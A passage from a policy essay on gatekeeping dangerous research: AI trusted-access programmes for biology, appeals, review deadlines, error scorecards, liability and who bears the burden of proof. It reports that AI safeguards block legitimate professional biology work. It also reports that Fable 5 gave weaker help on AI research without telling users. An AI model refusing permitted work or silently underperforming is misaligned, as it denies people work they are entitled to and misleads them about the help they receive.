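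If 1 in 5,000 requests from verified accounts came from a thief or a malicious employee, the risk would exceed the limit again. A programme therefore has to monitor use after verification as well as check applicants.

Anthropic built its Life Sciences Verification Program because its Fable models still block professional biology. In August 2026, Anthropic said it had enrolled the first participants and was developing the programme with the US government. According to Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1*, participants use Claude Mythos 5.1, which is the same model as Fable 5.1 but with biology safeguards suited to professional research. All other safeguards stay in place. Much of the value is in protein design. Nearly half of the proteins that Mythos 5.1 designed to bind to 12 targets worked in laboratory tests, compared with a typical 10–15%.

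Access was at first limited to a set of US organisations. By November, life scientists could apply to use the next version, according to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*. By default, Anthropic keeps users' data for 30 days to monitor safety. It is also introducing a system that monitors prompts and answers while they stay on the customer's own infrastructure, which would suit companies that don't want to hand over unpublished drug designs.

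OpenAI's *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research*, which covers its mainline models, gives more detail about what applicants must show. Applicants must prove their identity, affiliation and authority to apply, and their research purpose must fit the institution's mission. Approved uses range from vaccine development to supervised teaching. The form also covers internal controls, such as channels for reporting misconduct, background checks where appropriate, and a named person who watches for insider threats. Customers must tell OpenAI within 24 hours about any suspected misuse or unauthorised access.

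OpenAI is more selective with GPT-Rosalind, its specialised biology model. Axios' *OpenAI launches new AI model for life sciences research* (2026) reported in April that OpenAI was offering the model to selected enterprise customers with strong security and governance controls. OpenAI's *Life Science Research Special Access Program* admits that the company's standard safeguards can create "high friction" for some researchers doing beneficial work.

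The data and software behind Microsoft's protein study could help an attacker as well as other scientists, so Microsoft gave control of access to IBBIS, a biosecurity nonprofit. Researchers state their identity, affiliation and intended use, and an expert committee decides whether to approve them. Microsoft sorted the material into tiers by hazard, so a researcher who needs only a summary doesn't have to qualify for the software. Approved users sign agreements with confidentiality terms. The arrangement also provides for declassifying material when the risk subsides, and for another organisation to take over if IBBIS closes. Microsoft paid for an endowment, so IBBIS doesn't need fees from the people it screens. However, IBBIS can't cut off a user as an AI developer can by closing an account, because it can't take back files that somebody has already copied.

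*Know Your Scientist* (Feldman, Feldman and Anton, 2026) proposes a common system for biological design tools, modelled on the "know your customer" rules that banks use against money laundering. Researchers would apply through their institution, which would confirm who they are and vouch for the work. The company hosting the tool would decide which institutions to trust, and require more of them for more dangerous models. It would then screen the tool's outputs and watch for patterns that don't fit the stated purpose. If a vaccine researcher generated a sequence resembling an influenza protein, a reviewer would check the stated purpose and let the work continue, but the same output from someone who claimed to study mitochondria would lead to closer review.

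| Programme | Who decides | What it unlocks | Checks after approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Anthropic** | Anthropic, working with the US government | Mythos, with biology safeguards for professionals | 30 days of data by default |
| **OpenAI** | OpenAI | Biology work on its mainline models | Customer oversees use and reports misuse within 24 hours |
| **Microsoft and IBBIS** | Expert biosecurity committee | Data and software, in tiers | Signed usage agreement |
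| **Feldman and colleagues** (proposal) | Researcher's institution, then the host | Design tools, according to their risk | Screening of outputs and behaviour |

The proposal has the most complete monitoring, but nobody has tested it. Feldman and colleagues argue that a one-time application would add little burden, since researchers already need approval for grants and laboratory work, but they don't measure that burden. They also argue that someone outside an institution has little reason to use the most powerful design tools alone, because a design has no practical effect until a laboratory makes and tests it. That argument is strong for a tool that designs whole genomes but much weaker for one that predicts a protein's shape.

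### Who gets left out, and who gets too much trust

Applying is hardest for small teams. If the paperwork takes 40 hours, that is 24 minutes per person for a laboratory with 100 users, but a full working week for an independent researcher. A two-person company may be unable to separate duties or appoint somebody to watch for insider threats. OpenAI also makes customers pay for third-party claims that arise when their credentials are used in breach of the terms, which a large drug company can afford more easily than a start-up.

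Access rules based on nationality can exclude people regardless of their work. Limiting Mythos 5.1 to US organisations shut out foreign laboratories with excellent safety records. Anthropic's rules for a separate programme, which gives scientists free usage credits, exclude legal residents of several countries, including China, Iran and Russia. Sanctions and export controls sometimes leave a company little choice. But when Anthropic reviewed activity linked to institutions of adversarial states, it found mostly ordinary civilian science, so nationality alone is a poor guide to whether a project is dangerous.

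Feldman and colleagues would let institutions sponsor independent researchers and visiting scholars. The sponsor would vet the person, oversee the work and risk its own standing if something went wrong. Most universities would gain nothing from this, so many would probably refuse. Feldman and colleagues suggest that a refusal to sponsor someone is a sign of risk. That could be badly unfair, since a university may refuse only because it has never heard of the applicant.

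People without a large institution have better options. IBBIS can assess an individual's intended use without relying on an employer's paperwork alone. Under NTI's guidance, funders consider paying for better biosafety before they decline a proposal. Several levels of access would also help. Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) introduced three tiers for security researchers, who apply for the one that fits their work. A biology programme could similarly ask for less evidence from a small laboratory that only needs help with routine protein analysis.

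A screening system can also trust an institution too much. In 2010 the FBI concluded that Bruce Ivins, a scientist at the US Army's biodefence laboratory, had mailed the anthrax letters that killed five people in 2001. Ivins had died before any trial, and a National Academies panel later found that the scientific evidence alone could not prove where the anthrax came from. If the FBI was right, the attacker would have passed any check of identity, affiliation and expertise.

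Universities have an incentive to vouch for their own staff, so Feldman and colleagues would withdraw access from any institution that repeatedly vouched for people who misused the tools. The threat may encourage careful vetting, but it also gives universities a reason to hide incidents, and withdrawing access would punish hundreds of researchers who had done nothing wrong. Monitoring individual accounts avoids some of these problems. Trusted access should also cover only what a project needs, so that someone who steals a cancer researcher's account can't use it to work on pandemic viruses.

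### Who applies, and where refused applicants go

A gatekeeper's rules change which projects it receives. *Regulatory Errors with Endogenous Agendas* (Carpenter and Ting, 2007) models a company that knows more about its product than the regulator does and decides whether to test it further, submit it or give up. The regulator's errors therefore depend partly on which products companies choose to submit. A high approval rate might mean that the regulator is lenient, or that its standards have already discouraged weak applications.

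Aleksey Tetenov showed in *An Economic Theory of Statistical Testing* (2016) how a regulator could use the cost of a trial to deter companies that know their drugs are useless. If a trial costs $15 million and approval is worth $100 million, such a company gains nothing on average from running the trial when its chance of passing by luck is 15% or less. The regulator can therefore set the significance threshold at the trial's cost divided by the value of approval. Tetenov estimated that this threshold would be about 15% for an average late-stage drug trial, much looser than the FDA's usual 2.5%.

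The same reasoning applies to research applications. Let *a* be the chance of approval, *B* the value of approval to the applicant, *C* the cost of applying and *P* the penalty after a rejection. Somebody who cares only about these amounts will apply if

*aB* > *C* + (1 − *a*)*P*.

Suppose a careless researcher has a dangerous project with a 5% chance of approval and a value of 100, and applying costs 2. The expected gain is 5, so the researcher applies. A penalty of 10 for rejected applications raises the expected cost to 11.5 and deters the researcher. But an attacker who values approval at 1,000 expects to gain 50 and applies anyway.

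Penalties can also deter honest applicants. A small laboratory with a safe project worth 3 and a 95% chance of approval expects to gain 2.85. If the penalty for rejection is 10, its expected cost is 2.5, so it still applies. If the gatekeeper doubles the penalty to 20, the laboratory's expected cost rises to 3 and it stays away, while the attacker's is 21, which is still low enough for the attacker to apply. Penalties should therefore apply to lying or breaking the terms, and not to honest applicants who are rejected. The 2026 US pathogen policy goes further, since it allows researchers to be punished for failing to recognise a dangerous result.

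Tetenov's result also depends on the applicant knowing that the product is bad and caring about the money. A virologist who wrongly believes an experiment is safe will apply regardless of the fee.

Refused applicants may go to another provider. If one AI provider stops 95% of dangerous requests and another stops only 20%, someone who tries both gets help about 81% of the time. A market with many providers works like Sah and Stiglitz's polyarchy, because one approval is enough. Weidener and colleagues found in a protein-design test that real providers can differ by about this much. A strict provider still reduces the danger if its model is much more capable than its competitors' models, but that advantage shrinks as they improve.

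Feldman and colleagues propose shared exclusion lists, so that a user who loses access to one platform for misuse can't move to another. This would make the polyarchy more like a hierarchy, which wrongly rejects more people. If five platforms each wrongly exclude 1% of honest users, and their mistakes are independent, a shared list would bar almost 5% of honest users from all five. The proposal requires human review before anyone loses access, which should reduce such mistakes. A shared list should also cover only proven misuse, because a refused question is much weaker evidence. Trusted access also helps limit switching between platforms, since a biologist who can get approval has less reason to look for a provider without checks.

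### Appeals

An appeal gives a rejected project another chance of approval, so it reduces false rejections but increases false approvals. Suppose each reviewer judges 90% of safe projects and 90% of dangerous ones correctly. If every rejected project appeals to a second, independent reviewer, it needs only one approval from the two, and 99% of safe projects and 19% of dangerous ones get through. If a panel of three such reviewers decides appeals by majority instead, the figures are 99.7% and 12.5%. The appeal body therefore has to be more accurate than the first reviewer, as well as independent of it.

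New information can make the decision on appeal more accurate. An applicant who learns that the gatekeeper was worried about aerosols can explain the containment or drop that part of the experiment. Applicants therefore need to know why they were rejected, though the gatekeeper may have to leave out details that would teach an attacker how to pass. A scientist from the relevant field and a biosafety expert, neither involved in the first decision, could hear most appeals. For the most dangerous work, the panel should also include someone with no stake in the project or the gatekeeper.

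AI developers offer much less than this. OpenAI's terms let it suspend or end access in its "sole discretion", with no route of appeal or deadline for its decisions. Applicants who don't get GPT-Rosalind "may be eligible for future access", according to OpenAI's *Request access*. Anthropic calls the decisions in its free credits programme "final and binding". That is normal for a prize, since losing one doesn't stop anyone's research, but it would be a poor rule for access to a tool that a laboratory depends on.

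A developer that suspects an attack could reasonably suspend the account at once, then have somebody else review the suspension within a few days.

### When the deadline passes

A deadline means little unless something happens when the gatekeeper misses it. The 2026 US policy gives its review body 90 days "where practicable", so a late review continues. Regulators have used all three of the main alternatives.

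| If the deadline passes | Example | Main danger |
|---|---|---|
| **The project can proceed** | A US drug trial can start 30 days after the FDA receives the application, unless the agency objects | An overloaded gatekeeper approves by accident |
| **The project stays blocked** | A new drug needs the FDA's approval before sale, however late the decision | Delay becomes a refusal without reasons |
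| **Another body decides** | A Medicare Advantage insurer that misses the deadline for an appeal must send it to an independent reviewer | The second body becomes overloaded too |

Automatically approving flagged proposals when reviewers miss a deadline is dangerous. In the running example, if reviewers miss the deadline for 5% of the 509 flagged proposals, about 25 will proceed without a decision. Those 25 will include an average of about 0.5 dangerous proposals, as many as the screen misses in a year. An attacker could also flood the gatekeeper with applications to make it miss deadlines.

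The default should therefore depend on the tier. Low-risk work can proceed if nobody objects within a few days. An uncertain case should go to a second group of reviewers who have time to decide it. Research that could cause a catastrophe should stay blocked, but the gatekeeper should have to give the applicant a written reason for the delay and a new decision date. Review groups need enough staff to meet these limits, since rushed decisions may be worse, as the disputed studies of FDA deadlines suggest.

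The time limit on a gatekeeper's decision should pause while the applicant answers questions. Otherwise an applicant could delay an answer until approval became automatic. The gatekeeper should also have to ask all its questions together where it can, because a reviewer who pauses a 30-day limit with one new question every month can stretch it to a year.

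## Who answers for the gatekeeper's errors

A gatekeeper whose only mandate is to prevent harm has no duty to count the research it stops. This effectively sets *R*, the loss from a false rejection, to zero. The threshold *R*/(*A* + *R*) is then also zero, so the gatekeeper does its job best by refusing everything. Few regulators go that far, but the wording of their mandates still affects which errors they have to explain.

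### A nuclear regulator's new mission

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) licenses American reactors. World Nuclear News' *US NRC adds 'enabling' focus to mission statement* quotes the old mission statement, in which the NRC promised "reasonable assurance of adequate protection" of public health and safety. This standard allowed some risk, but the statement left out the electricity people would go without if the NRC refused a licence.

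The ADVANCE Act, which President Biden signed in July 2024, required the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) to update its mission statement. An NRC staff paper quotes the Act's instruction that regulation must be efficient and must not "unnecessarily limit" civilian nuclear energy or its benefits to society. In January, NRC (2025) published the new statement, which says the agency protects the public "by enabling the safe and secure use and deployment" of nuclear technology.

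The new words changed little at first. According to the American Nuclear Society's *Nuclear power's new rule book* (2026), the NRC initially argued that "efficient" meant what it had meant in the agency's principles since 1991. A stronger push came in May 2025, when President Trump ordered the NRC to rewrite its rules by the end of 2026 and made it national policy to quadruple nuclear capacity by 2050. The order set deadlines of 18 months for reviewing new reactors and 12 months for licence renewals. By July, the NRC was reporting in its *Nuclear Regulatory Commission Statement to Stakeholders* (2025) that recent reactor reviews had finished early and under budget.

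Martucci (2026), in *A 'wholesale revision' of US nuclear rules is on the table*, counts several dozen new rulemakings since the order. One proposal would reduce reporting of non-emergency events, relax control room staffing rules and change earthquake risk requirements. Most of the rewrite was still at the proposal stage in the autumn. The first major reactor rule to become final, in October, lets companies support their applications with test data from government demonstration reactors (Newsroom America's *NRC Finalizes Rule to Streamline Licensing* (2026)). In November the NRC narrowed the work of its independent safety committee to novel designs and other safety-significant issues, partly to meet the deadlines. The committee's chairman supported the change, according to Newsroom America's *NRC Streamlines Advisory Committee Role to Speed Advanced Nuclear Licensing* (2026).

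Critics fear that the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) is becoming a promoter of the industry it regulates. Its predecessor, the Atomic Energy Commission, both promoted and regulated nuclear power until Congress split it up in 1974. When the ADVANCE Act passed, Edwin Lyman, a physicist at the Union of Concerned Scientists, warned that the NRC's new mission would lead it to enforce only a bare minimum of safety. The Breakthrough Institute's *Considering Nuclear Energy's Benefit to Society* defends the change, arguing that the purpose of the Act was to advance the benefits of nuclear energy.

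Accident records are unlikely to settle this question soon. If the new rules doubled each reactor's yearly chance of a serious accident from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 5,000, the chance of at least one such accident among about 95 reactors in ten years would rise from about 9% to about 17%. Either way, the most likely result would be a decade without one. Faster reviews, by contrast, show up within months. It is also hard to separate the effect of the Act from that of the president's order, which followed closely and was much more specific.

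A research gatekeeper's mandate should require it to count the benefits of research without making it responsible for the growth of any industry. The mandate could do both by telling the gatekeeper to minimise total expected harm, including harm from lost or delayed research, instead of setting a target for the number of approvals.

### A scorecard for both errors

A mandate to count both kinds of error means little if the gatekeeper publishes only one of them, or only how quickly it reviews proposals. A yearly scorecard could give four results equal prominence. The figures here are for an invented gatekeeper that received 100,000 proposals and rejected 5,000.

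| Measure | Result | Source |
|---|---|---|
| **False approvals** | 5% of dangerous test proposals (range 2% to 11%) | 100 planted proposals |
| **False rejections** | 20% of rejections (range 16% to 24%) | Blind review of 400 rejections |
| **Time to decision** | Half within 6 days, a tenth over 80 days | Logs |
| **Reversals on appeal** | 90 of 300 appeals | Appeal records |

The scorecard can give false approvals and false rejections equal prominence without treating them as equally bad. It should state how many times as bad the gatekeeper considers a false approval, so that readers can substitute their own ratio. If 100 of the 100,000 proposals were dangerous, the gatekeeper approved about five of them and wrongly rejected about 1,000 safe ones. If a false approval is 999 times as bad as a false rejection, the false approvals matter about five times as much in total as the false rejections.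 If it is nine times as bad, the false rejections matter about 22 times as much in total.

Each measure is open to gaming. A gatekeeper could halve its false-rejection rate by counting 5,000 junk applications as rejections, because the same 1,000 mistakes would then be 10% of all rejections instead of 20%. It could informally tell applicants to expect a refusal, so that they withdraw and the figures omit them. It could also decide easy cases in five days and leave hard ones open for a year, and the average time for decided cases would still be five days. Few reversals on appeal may mean that the first decisions were good, or that the appeal panel is reluctant to overrule its colleagues.

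An auditor can block most of these tricks by fixing the definitions before the year starts, adding withdrawn proposals to the sample, and reporting how long undecided cases have waited. The auditor should also choose the samples and write the planted proposals. The false-approval figure is worthless if the gatekeeper's staff can recognise the tests.

Some details have to stay secret. The overall miss rate can be public, but a table showing that the screen missed three of four proposals about a particular toxin would help an attacker choose where to try. The planted proposals, the exact cut-offs and any unfixed weaknesses also belong in a confidential annex. The number of rejections, the waiting times and the reasons people appealed rarely need to be secret. A gatekeeper could hide an embarrassing result by calling it dangerous, so the auditor should decide what goes in the annex and publish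 how many findings it contains.

### Separate jobs

AI developers currently do most of these jobs themselves. Anthropic wrote the rules for Fable 5's biology classifier, ran it and tested it. A developer that does all three can hide a bad result by changing the definition of a mistake.

For research that could cause a catastrophe, a public body should set the threshold. The developer or funder can run the screen, since it has the software and the staff. The auditor needs access to the old and new versions of any model that changes, and appeals need to go to a panel whose budget and appointments the operator doesn't control. For low-risk work, the operator can set its own threshold but should publish it.

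Proposals from the AI companies are vaguest about these institutions. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) finds that OpenAI's plan for regulation gives far more detail on how federal law would override state law than on thresholds, measurement methods or assessors. A draft federal bill that Anthropic circulated in Congress in autumn 2026 does provide for outside evaluators, who would register with the Commerce Department and report an imminent risk within 72 hours. According to Stanciuc's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026), the bill would let an AI company pay its own evaluator as long as the payment did not depend on the result.

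That condition is too weak if the company also chooses the evaluator, who may want to be hired again. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research institute, predicted that evaluators would compete to offer the least demanding audit at the lowest price. Evidence from pollution auditing supports this worry. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues studied factories in Gujarat, India, that normally hired their own auditors. They randomly selected half the factories, assigned them auditors by lottery, paid the auditors from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings. Those auditors were much less likely to pass a factory that broke the limits, and the factories then polluted less. The experiment changed several things at once, so it does not show which mattered most, but a levy on AI developers could fund the same arrangement.

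### Reasons, records and expiry dates

A specific written reason lets an applicant correct a mistake and lets an auditor check whether the gatekeeper followed its own rule. "Rejected for biosecurity reasons" is too vague for either purpose. A useful reason would give the rule, the estimated risk, the threshold and the deciding evidence, with any dangerous detail removed.

The June order that took Fable 5 and Mythos 5 offline came without a public explanation. The Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank, criticised the lack of a reasoned and transparent process. R Street Institute's *Anthropic model takedown fuels warning of 'ad hoc' AI regulation* reports a warning from Neil Chilson and Adam Thierer, two policy analysts who oppose heavy AI regulation, that unexplained orders would make companies slow to release new models. A count of blocked models would not include any such deterrent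 effect.

For each decision, the log should record the version of the model and the rules, the score, the human reviewer's own estimate and any override, so that an auditor can rerun the decision a year later. Users also need notice when the rules or the model change. Fable 5's hidden limits on AI research did not meet this requirement, because affected users weren't told they were getting weaker help. The notice can be general where detail would help an attacker. For example, "we now restrict more requests about toxin design" is enough for a biologist to know why an old workflow has stopped working.

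Restrictions should also expire unless somebody renews them with current evidence. In the earlier example, after a run of bad luck, an operator blocked nine of 50 kinds of research that were safe enough to allow, and no new evidence could clear them. If the blocks expired and ten more projects of each kind went ahead, about seven of the nine kinds would have a clean new record. Rijo (2026), in *Draft bill tied to Anthropic would let courts halt AI models*, reports that under Anthropic's draft bill, a court's first suspension of a model would last only 45 days and evaluators would reassess models every 180 days.

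Both restrictions and approvals can have expiry dates, and the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has proposed removing the dates from its approvals of standard reactor designs. An expiry date makes the regulator recheck an approval for danger or a restriction for overcaution. For pandemic viruses, a restriction should not lapse just because an office missed a deadline. A higher body should have to renew or lift it and publish the decision.

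### Liability for approval and for refusal

American law gives people harmed by an approval a slightly better chance of compensation than people harmed by a refusal. In *Berkovitz v. United States* (1988), the Supreme Court let a family sue the government over a polio vaccine that had infected their child. The family alleged that officials had licensed it without the test data the government's own rules required. The government remains immune when officials follow the rules but judge badly. A company that the FDA refuses can ask a court to overturn the decision or to end an unreasonable delay, but it will rarely get damages. Patients have even less recourse. In 2007 a federal appeals court ruled that terminally ill people have no constitutional right to drugs that the FDA has not approved.

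Suppose a false approval is nine times as bad as a false rejection. The gatekeeper should then reject research that has more than a 10% chance of being dangerous. If it pays for false approvals but not for false rejections, it saves the most money by rejecting everything. Giving it the right incentive doesn't require charging it the full loss for either error. If it pays a tenth of both losses, its cut-off is 0.1/(0.9 + 0.1), which is still 10%.

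The losses from a wrongful refusal are hard to prove. A virologist can document six months of salaries paid while a study was on hold, but not the vaccine the study might have produced. Courts would therefore undercount *R* even if the law allowed such claims.

It makes more sense to hold a gatekeeper liable for breaking its own procedure, whether the breach helps or hurts the applicant. It might owe compensation if it approved a project without the required safety plan, ignored a deadline, or rejected an applicant under a rule it never published. If it followed the procedure and made an honest mistake, it would not be liable, but the mistake would still appear on the scorecard.

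The people who do the research should bear the main liability for accidents, since they control the laboratory. But a laboratory with $50 million in assets could pay only 0.005% of the damage from a $1 trillion pandemic. Insurance raises the amount available, although Gabriel Weil and Mackenzie Arnold argue in comments published by LawAI (2025) that it complements clear liability and does not replace it. For the worst risks, neither liability nor insurance can substitute for reviewing the research in advance.

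### Who has to prove the danger

When the evidence is inconclusive, the outcome depends on who has to prove what. The 1962 drug amendments require companies to show that a drug is safe and effective. Anthropic's draft bill would put the burden of proof on the government in decisions about the release and use of AI models.

According to Stanciuc, the Commerce Department could block a model only by convincing a federal court of a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The risk would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, adds that the court would not defer to the department or the evaluators, and would have to consider the harm that blocking the model would do to the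 developer, users and the public.

Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode objected that the draft does not tell the court to consider the harm from leaving the model available. He thought the draft would probably make it harder to block a model than it is under existing law. Hashim considers the draft worse than the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill introduced in July that would set standards for evaluators.

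Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, answered that the power to halt a model is substantial and that the law should guard against its abuse. He also accepted that the bar could not be so high that the government never used the power when it was needed. The company promised to revise the bill's wording on state laws and said it was open to discussing the rest. Zvi Mowshowitz, who quotes the full reply in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (2026), was not persuaded. He argues that the government should be able to take a model down first and debate the decision afterwards, because some AI disasters would be permanent.

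Anthropic has a commercial interest in a high bar, but its fear of abuse has some basis. According to EFF, the government declared the company a "supply chain risk" after it refused certain military and surveillance uses, and a court temporarily halted the sanctions. The draft might not have prevented the June shutdown, however. It reportedly bars other agencies from suspending a model, but Cimino said it would leave in place export controls, which the government used in June. Officials could therefore use them again to avoid the demanding court test.

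The threshold formula can help decide who should bear the burden of proof. Suppose the evidence is inconclusive for 20 models, and one in 100 such models is dangerous. If the government bears the burden, all 20 stay available, including an expected 0.2 dangerous ones. If the developers bear it, all 20 are blocked, including an expected 19.8 harmless ones. Counting each false rejection as a loss of 1 and each false approval as a loss of 9, the expected losses are 1.8 and 19.8, so the government should bear the burden. If a false approval counts as 999 instead, the expected losses are about 200 and 19.8, so the developers should bear it.

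The standard of proof also affects how a court weighs the two errors. A court that blocks a model only if it is more likely than not to cause a disaster treats blocking a safe model as being as bad as allowing a dangerous one. If the court only requires that a 1% risk of disaster more likely than not exists, it treats allowing a dangerous model as 99 times worse than blocking a safe one. A law that uses the word "risk" should specify how large a risk is required.

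Developers also know far more about their models than the government does, which is another reason to put some of the burden on them. One compromise would let the government impose a block for a few days on limited evidence, then require it to prove more the longer the block lasts. The developer would have to hand over its test results. This would give officials time to act in an emergency without letting a weak suspicion become a permanent ban, and the same arrangement would suit a suspended experiment.

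### AI in FDA reviews

In June 2025 the FDA gave its staff Elsa, a large language model tool that can summarise reports of side effects, compare drug labels and help write documents and code. In December the agency announced AI agents, which can carry out several steps of a task, to support pre-approval reviews, inspections and office work. It made their use optional and said people would oversee them. The number of AI uses the FDA reported rose by 148% between 2024 and 2025, according to a Bipartisan Policy Center count cited in *The FDA was all in on AI. Will that change?* (Bilodeau, 2026).

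CNN reported in July 2025 that Elsa had invented studies and misrepresented real ones, according to current and former FDA employees. The agency's head of AI acknowledged that Elsa, like other language models, could make things up. The accounts show that such errors happened but not how often, or whether any affected a decision.

An FDA official, not Elsa, signs each approval or refusal. The signature makes the official responsible, but it protects patients only if the official has checked the evidence. A reviewer can catch an invented study by looking for it, but an omission is harder to notice. If Elsa summarises 200 reports of side effects and leaves out the four that mention liver failure, a reviewer who checks every sentence of the summary against its source will find nothing wrong. The FDA could test for this by planting known side effects in sets of old reports and counting how many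 reach the summary. The review file should also record which parts a model drafted and which original documents the official read.

Responsibility for the tools themselves became less clear in 2026. FDA Commissioner Martin Makary, who had championed them, left in May, and the agency lost its chief AI officer and its acting chief information officer. Acting commissioner Kyle Diamantas said AI remained a top priority, but Tala Fakhouri, an AI and regulatory strategy executive, told Bilodeau that it was unclear who now led and governed the work across the agency. The FDA has since appointed a deputy commissioner for technology and AI, according to RAPS's *FDA names permanent CDER, CBER directors, new deputy commissioner for AI*. In November the agency was still describing AI tools for its scientific reviewers, though it now calls the technology "super intelligence" under a September executive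 order (FDA, 2026).
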